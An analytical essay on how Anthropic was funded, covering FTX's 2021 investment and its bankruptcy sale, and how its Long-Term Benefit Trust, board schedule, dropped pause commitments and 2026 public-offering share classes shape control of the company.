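If Bankman-Fried had declined in October 2021, the simplest alternative is that the other five investors would have gone ahead, giving Anthropic at most $204 million from both rounds. The total would have been lower, because Ellison and Singh would have been very unlikely to invest in a company their boss had turned down. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research had both invested in the Series A without FTX, so they didn't need Bankman-Fried to reassure them.

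Anthropic would then have looked for a new lead investor in the winter and early spring. Based on what Cohere, Adept and Inflection raised between February and May 2022, a round of about $100 million seems a reasonable guess, perhaps with Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research adding to it. Anthropic would then have raised about $250 million altogether, a little over a third of the actual total.

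Hardly any other investor could have put $500 million into Anthropic. Spark's $75 million investment in 2023 was the largest in the firm's history, and Razavi wrote two long memos to persuade her partners to approve it. Anthropic would have needed almost seven investments of that size to replace FTX's, and most venture firms were still unwilling to make one.

The price would have been an obstacle too. Forbes puts the valuation in Spark's round at $5 billion. Excluding the $450 million raised in the round, Anthropic was valued at about $4.6 billion in May 2023, only a quarter more than FTX's investment had implied in October 2021. In between, ChatGPT had made AI very fashionable among investors, and Anthropic had built a working rival. Professional investors who would pay only a little more than Bankman-Fried after all that would surely have paid much less than he did in 2021. The FTX scandal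 may have lowered the 2023 price, but only a large reduction would change this conclusion. At a valuation of $1.5 billion, for example, Anthropic would have had to sell a third of itself to raise $500 million, and the founders would probably have chosen to raise less.

Anthropic needed far less than $704 million to stay open. If it had raised no second round, and had still employed an average of 20 people in 2021, 70 in 2022 and 120 in the first five months of 2023, its staff would have cost $70 million at $500,000 per person per year. That would have left $54 million of the Series A for computing, enough for one or two projects on the scale of GPT-3. These staff numbers are guesses, but a company with so little cash would have hired fewer people, which would have made survival easier. With $250 million, it could have reached the middle of 2023 comfortably.

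FTX's money was therefore not necessary for Anthropic to exist, but it may have been necessary for a more ambitious project. If training a serious competitor to OpenAI's models by the end of 2022 required a hypothetical $400 million, Anthropic could have done it only with FTX's investment. Some such threshold must exist. People who say that Bankman-Fried made Anthropic possible usually mean a company that could compete with OpenAI, not one that could merely pay its staff.

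Huxiu's writer goes further and argues that Bankman-Fried's money carried Anthropic through its difficult early period, because OpenAI had Microsoft behind it and DeepMind had Google, while Anthropic had no cloud company to supply computers. That was true in 2022, but Anthropic could look for a rich partner of its own, and it did so next.

### Google, Spark Capital and Amazon

Google was the first large company to invest. Newspapers reported in February 2023 that it had invested roughly $300 million. That amount matches the slides from late 2022, which list Anthropic's total funding as $1 billion, about $300 million more than it raised in its first two rounds. Spark's $450 million round followed in May, with Google among the investors. In September Amazon promised up to $4 billion, eight times what FTX had paid, and initially invested $1.25 billion.

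Google's money came about 14 months after October 2021, Spark's after 19 months and Amazon's after 23. By May 2023, Google and the Spark group had together invested $750 million, 50% more than FTX. If their money could have replaced FTX's, Anthropic without FTX would have been short of money for at most a little over a year and a half.

However, these investors were buying into a company that FTX had helped to build. Without FTX's $500 million, Anthropic might have had a weaker model or no working chatbot, and a much shorter waiting list. Google might have paid less for its stake or waited longer to invest.

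But two of the main reasons for investing in 2023 had nothing to do with FTX. One was ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have released anyway and which sent investors looking for a similar company. The other was that Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3, which they did before they met Bankman-Fried. Razavi cited that work to Forbes, while saying that investing took a lot of faith. Forbes also reports that most traditional venture firms stayed away even then, because they feared spending billions on a company that looked like an also-ran. A smaller Anthropic would have looked more like an also-ran, and it might have had to accept a lower price or a closer tie to Google. But it is hard to believe that nobody would have funded the builders of GPT-3 in the first half of 2023.

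Without FTX, Anthropic would very probably still have existed, but with perhaps a third of the money until 2023 and large models that arrived a year or so later. The delay could have had lasting effects. Researchers who want to work with the biggest models may leave a laboratory that can't afford them, and customers who have built their software around one company's model are reluctant to switch. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon hired Adept's founders and many of their colleagues, although both startups had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. A weaker Anthropic might have lost its staff the same way. But Amazon and Google had their own reasons to support an independent rival to OpenAI, and Anthropic had the strongest team among the candidates.

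### FTX's collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic had received FTX's money more than a year earlier, so it lost no cash in the collapse. Bankman-Fried had no board seat to give up. The main immediate change was that the largest outside stake in Anthropic now belonged to a bankruptcy estate, which had to raise money for creditors. The estate was bound to sell the stake eventually, to buyers Anthropic had not chosen.

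It helped Anthropic greatly that FTX's shares were non-voting. If they had carried ordinary votes, a court-appointed administrator would have controlled those votes during the year Anthropic was negotiating with Amazon, and could have sold the shares to the highest bidder.

When FTX failed, Anthropic lost the person most likely to lead its next funding round, Sam Bankman-Fried, though he might not have been able to do so. Huxiu puts his fortune at its peak at more than $10 billion, much of it in cryptocurrency and in FTX itself. By July 2025, according to Big Technology, Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $3 billion. Even an honest and solvent Bankman-Fried could not have matched that for long, and he had no data centres to offer, so Anthropic would have needed a cloud company as an investor whether or not FTX had failed.

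FTX's failure probably brought that change forward and made it more complete. In its first two rounds, Anthropic had relied mainly on people who feared what AI might do. After November 2022, some of them had lost much of their money, and none could replace FTX. The new investors wanted returns, and Google and Amazon also wanted customers for their computers. Anthropic had already decided to sell to businesses, and in September 2023 Dario Amodei told Fortune that many of its early customers were companies that cared a lot about models not doing anything unpredictable. Safety was a selling point for these customers, so, at least at first, the founders' interest in it fitted the new investors' interest in revenue better than one might have expected.

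### The bankruptcy sales

In February 2024 FTX's administrators asked the court for permission to sell the shares. According to Unchained, they wanted to benefit from enthusiasm for AI and to sell before Anthropic raised more money and diluted the stake again. They kept their target price secret, arguing that publishing it could lead to lower offers, The Block reported. Judge John Dorsey approved the plan that month. Press reports at the time put Anthropic's valuation between $15 billion and $18 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*.

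The first sale, in March, brought in $884 million for two thirds of the shares. ATIC Third International Investment Company, which is linked to Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala, took 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried and Ellison had both worked, paid nearly $100 million, and its head of quantitative research, Craig Falls, bought another $20 million worth for himself. Funds managed by Fidelity paid $44 million. The Ford Foundation and the venture firm HOF Capital were among the dozens of smaller buyers. (Grigera Naón has Jane Street spending $1.34 billion, but that is what the estate received from everyone.)

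The administrators sold the remaining 15 million shares about two months later. Haqshanas reports a price of about $30 a share, the same as in the first sale, in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*, and Huxiu puts the proceeds at $452 million. The two sales raised $1.336 billion, 2.7 times what FTX had paid, and covered about a sixth of the $8 billion shortfall in customers' accounts. The buyers paid the estate for existing shares, so none of this money went to Anthropic, and the sales have no bearing on whether the company could have found replacement funding.

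Bankman-Fried has complained that the administrators sold too early, and the shares have risen since. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the company sold shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and that the price was above $110 on 1 December.

Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) values FTX's old stake at $43.28 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. This is well below the $120 billion that 8% of $1.5 trillion would give, because Anthropic issued many more shares between 2024 and 2026 and the same holding is now a much smaller part of the company. The valuation comes to 445 million shares, ten times the number FTX bought, which implies that Anthropic had split each old share into ten. The table follows the same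 holding from 2021. Its May 2026 row uses the pre-split price of $589.01 a share that Forge Global's *Anthropic stock* lists for that month's round.

| Date | Value of all Anthropic | FTX's original holding, share of company | Value of that holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021, purchase | $3.7 billion | 13.56% | $500 million |
| Spring 2024, bankruptcy sales | About $17 billion | 7.84% | $1.34 billion |
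| May 2026, private round | $965 billion | 2.7% | $26 billion |
| November 2026, public offering | About $1.5 trillion | 2.5% | $37 billion |
| 1 December 2026, at $110 a share | About $2 trillion | 2.5% | $49 billion |

Dilution did not reduce the value of FTX's stake, because each new group of investors paid a much higher price than the last. The administrators' worry about it in 2024 was misplaced, but their decision to sell is easier to defend. They owed money to people who had lost their savings, and keeping the shares would have meant gambling with those people's money, as Bankman-Fried had done, for another two and a half years.

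The sales also determined who would profit from the largest early investment in Anthropic. Tallinn justified his shares partly by his plan to spend the gains on AI safety. A supporter of FTX's investment in 2021 could have made the same argument for Bankman-Fried, who had promised to give his fortune away. Instead, FTX's creditors received $1.34 billion from the sales, and any gain since then belongs to Abu Dhabi, Jane Street and the other buyers.

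## Who set Anthropic's corporate structure

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the investors in its first two rounds had almost no formal power over the company. Amazon and Google, which owned far more of it, had no general voting rights. Seven founders and a handful of trustees without a financial stake together controlled the board. The contracts for the 2021 Series A already included an early version of this arrangement, so Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other first investors had at least agreed to it. It is less clear whether the founders needed investors like them to get it.

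### The company and the trust

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors and can remove or sue them. Because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh, alongside shareholders' interests, those of other people the company affects and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore hold back a profitable model for safety reasons with much less fear of a lawsuit. But nobody outside the company can make them do so, because only shareholders can elect or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this gap as the reason for adding a trust.

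The trust exists to pursue the same purpose as the company, not to benefit any particular people. It has five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They own Class T stock, which gives them no share of the profits but lets them elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and to matter in extreme cases, for example by making sure that executives tested a new model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to release it first.

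The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter on the online forum LessWrong, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees cannot forbid such a transfer themselves, but they could replace the directors they elected or ask them to vote against it.

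*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes further limits. The trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, but Anthropic may withhold some of it, such as customers' secrets. Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms. The three lawyers were Anthropic's outside counsel and designed the trust, so they know the documents well but are not independent judges of how well it works.

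### The schedule

Anthropic gave the trust its power in stages, saying that a young company works best with few people to consult and that an untested structure might need correcting. The 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic replaced the committee with the trust when it closed its Series C, led by Spark Capital, in May 2023. It promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

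| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Series A documents provide for the committee |
| 2023 | The new charter creates Class T stock, and a board seat for later investors |
| May 2024 | The trust appoints Jay Kreps, a software executive |
| July 2024 | The trust is due to control two of five seats |
| November 2024 | The trust is due to control three of five seats |
| February 2026 | The trust gains the right to elect four of seven directors |
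| April 2026 | Trust-appointed directors become a majority |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns, leaving three trust appointees among six directors |

The 2024 dates come from a TIME article that commenters quoted under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a critique on LessWrong. If Anthropic kept to them, the trust had the right to choose a majority 17 months before it had appointed one. One commenter thought that Daniela Amodei's seat had passed to the trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had left her in it. If so, they were entitled to do that and may have thought she was the best person for the job, but a founder then held one of the seats meant to check the founders.

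The trust appointees' majority, which began in April 2026, lasted about five weeks. The trust still had not replaced Kreps in late October, which left three trust appointees and three other directors on the board. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote on which the two groups split. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat.

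### The votes that can change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required supermajority rises over time. The lawyers call the third route a failsafe that protects shareholders if the trustees behave badly.

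Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had not published the percentages. He argued that if shareholders could abolish the trust whenever it did something they disliked, the threat alone might keep the trustees quiet. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, gave TIME a partial answer in 2024. Amazon and Google had no voting shares, so they would not count towards the supermajority, and the Series B stock, much of which FTX had originally bought, also carried no votes. This makes it unlikely that the big commercial investors could dissolve the trust, and it gives more weight to the shareholders who can vote, above all the founders and employees.

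The Anthropic charter that loops read in October 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, also reported that the trust's terms had not been disclosed, even though Anthropic was already seeking public investors.

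Earlier versions of the charter had another safeguard for investors. For certain decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, Anthropic needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. Three of five directors make up 60% and four of seven make up 57%, so a bare majority chosen by the trust would have needed one more vote. Because the threshold is just above 60%, whoever negotiated it probably had this situation in mind.

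### The first directors and trustees

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom Tallinn had wanted on the board, served on it with Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark. He stepped down in May 2024, when Kreps joined, to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had a "weak impression" that Open Philanthropy had the right to fill the seat until the trust took it over, and guessed that Open Philanthropy gave up the seat to distance itself from Anthropic. No published document confirms that right. If it existed, the early funders had arranged for the trust to replace their own representative, which would be strong evidence that they wanted the trust and did not merely tolerate it.

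Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted a year.

| First trustees | Position in 2023 | Tie to effective altruism | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded | Still serving |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | Worked on one of the movement's main causes | By autumn 2026 |
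| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Ran one of the movement's central organisations | By autumn 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center | Advised Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI | April 2024 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | First director of the Georgetown centre that Toner helped set up, which Open Philanthropy funded | December 2023 |

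Robinson's tie to effective altruism is the clearest and Bahl's is the weakest, but it would be hard to choose five people with such ties by accident. The founders, however, moved in the same circles as their first investors, so the choice doesn't show that the investors asked for any of them.

The two trustees who knew most about AI safety left first. Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees left when Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment. Three people from the movement or its edges had chosen the head of a data-software company, and the trust's later choices were also business executives. It appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, whom Shah praised for his leadership experience and philanthropy, and in 2026 Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug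 company Novartis. loops infers by elimination that the trust also appointed Chris Liddell, who had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and had worked in Donald Trump's White House.

By October 2026 the trustees were Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had joined and left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That is mostly fair, although Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the MIRI researchers whom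 Tallinn consulted before he invested. The trustees, who now choose most of Anthropic's directors, worry about AI in various ways, but only Shah has an obvious connection to effective altruism, the movement that supplied the company's first money.

### Did the founders need sympathetic investors?

Anthropic's first investors may have made its structure possible by accepting less control than venture capitalists would have. Tallinn took no board seat, and he and Moskovitz bought shares in a company that planned to give some board seats to people with no financial interest in it. A venture firm investing a large part of its clients' money might have rejected this plan or insisted on a veto over it.

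The other explanation is that the founders wanted the structure and could have imposed it on any investor. Morley and colleagues trace the trust to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful while laws lagged behind. Anthropic says it had been developing the trust since the company was founded. These accounts come from the company and its lawyers, who had strong reasons to credit the founders, but Tallinn's account agrees with them. He thought the founders had picked investors like him to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy, which suggests they already knew what kind of company they wanted.

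Later investors also accepted the trust. Spark and the other Series C investors invested as Anthropic created the Class T stock. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars without getting voting rights. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that Anthropic then sold them for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The structure may have deterred some buyers, but Anthropic still found enough others at that price.

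This doesn't show that investors would have accepted the same terms in 2021. By 2023 ChatGPT had made investors eager to own part of an AI company, and by 2026 Anthropic was one of the most valuable companies in the world. The later investors also got something in return. The Series C investors gained a board seat, and the rule about 61% of directors protected them on some decisions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that suppliers that own non-voting stock have contractual rights that their shares don't give them, though there is no evidence that they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Amazon and Google may even have preferred not to have votes, since competition regulators were already suspicious of big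 technology companies' stakes in AI laboratories.

Other evidence from the early years slightly favours the founders. The venture capitalists who turned Anthropic down reportedly asked what GPT-3 was, so they seem to have doubted the technology rather than the committee. Khosla had accepted a capped return from OpenAI by 2019, a much greater financial sacrifice than letting trustees choose directors later. The committee would not elect anyone until 2023, so an investor in 2021 could reasonably have put off arguing about it.

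But by then a venture firm would have been in a good position to win it. The lead investor in a first round usually gets voting shares and a say over new classes of stock. Anthropic needed to create a new class in 2023, and a firm that disliked the trust could have delayed the change or demanded a weaker trust. Tallinn and Moskovitz had no reason to do so, and their most useful contribution to the structure may have been not obstructing it two years after they invested.

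Drafts of the Series A contract would help settle this, because they might show who first wrote in the committee and whether anyone tried to remove it. An offer from the one venture capitalist out of 22 who apparently said yes would be even more useful. It would show whether that firm was willing to sign with the committee in place, and therefore whether the founders needed sympathetic investors to get it, at least that year. Spark's requests in 2023 would show how much a professional investor cared about the trust once it was about to gain real power. None of these documents is public.

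On current evidence, the founders look like the main source of the structure. They could almost certainly have formed a public benefit corporation with any investors, because investors gave up little by agreeing to one. With investors less tolerant than the early ones, the founders would probably still have got some kind of trust, but perhaps later, with fewer board seats to fill or an easier way for shareholders to overrule it.

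### The commitment to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing or releasing models if its safety measures were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped these unilateral commitments in February 2026. The decision is a good test of the trust because Anthropic had explained the trust's purpose using almost the same situation, a choice between careful evaluation and being first to market.

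The trust did not prevent the change, although according to the schedule TIME published, it had been entitled to elect a majority of directors for more than a year. Under the policy, a staff member had to send the board and the trust quarterly reports on how Anthropic was carrying out its commitments and where it was falling short. Stein-Perlman thought such reports mattered much less than power over board seats. A trustee who opposed the decision could have tried to persuade the directors and, if that failed, to persuade the other trustees to replace some directors, but that would have been a drastic response to a policy change.

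It is not known whether any trustee objected. The trustees may have agreed, because a laboratory that stops alone might just let less careful competitors get ahead. If so, the structure worked as its designers intended. It protects the directors' freedom to use their judgement about the mission and doesn't bind them to any particular promise.

It is also unclear whether the first funders would have stopped the change if they had kept more power. Tallinn wanted laboratories to accept a pause in 2023 and was disappointed when Anthropic would not sign the letter. But Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic's staff a year before the change, argued in 2025 that a company slowing down alone would achieve little. Anthropic took much the same position in its October 2026 prospectus. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt the rest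 of its proposals for controlling the pace of AI only if the whole industry did.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

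The prospectus supports part of the accusation. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic still answers this kind of criticism mainly by arguing that safety researchers need leading models to study. When it introduced the trust, it added that commercial success helps pay for those models, and that it could encourage a "race to the top" only if it remained a serious competitor. People who accept that answer can consider a company with this business plan responsible.

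The statement is better evidence of what people who worry about AI think of Anthropic than of how well the trust works. Tegmark, who signed this public attack on the company, founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. So Anthropic has not kept the confidence of everyone close to its early backers, and those who are unhappy don't have enough votes to do more than criticize it publicly.

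### The terms of the listing

Anthropic changed its share structure again for its public offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
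| T | The trust | No | Elects four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they therefore own about a tenth of the company but cast just over half of the general vote, and they will keep that majority after they give away most of their shares. The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the separate investor seat that Anthropic created in 2023 no longer exists. According to the prospectus, ordinary shareholders will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

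The trust does not have full control over its four board seats. One is a "designated" seat, according to Ifeng, a Chinese news site summarising a TechCrunch report. If the trust nominates somebody for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Anthropic can put her there because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder, in this case the trust, from its usual rules on independent committees.

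Suppose the founders and the trust fell out badly. The founders would choose three directors and the trust would freely choose three. If the designated seat was in dispute and the committee backed the founders, the employees would decide which side had a majority. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangements with OpenAI's in 2023, when staff helped bring Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote in this kind of dispute, and many would have valuable shares to consider when casting it.

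The first investors would have no special role in that dispute. Any ordinary shares they still own are part of the 49.9%, which the founders can outvote even if every other shareholder opposes them. The founders' special share will disappear once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust, which succeeded the committee in the 2021 contracts, could eventually have more power over Anthropic than the founders do.
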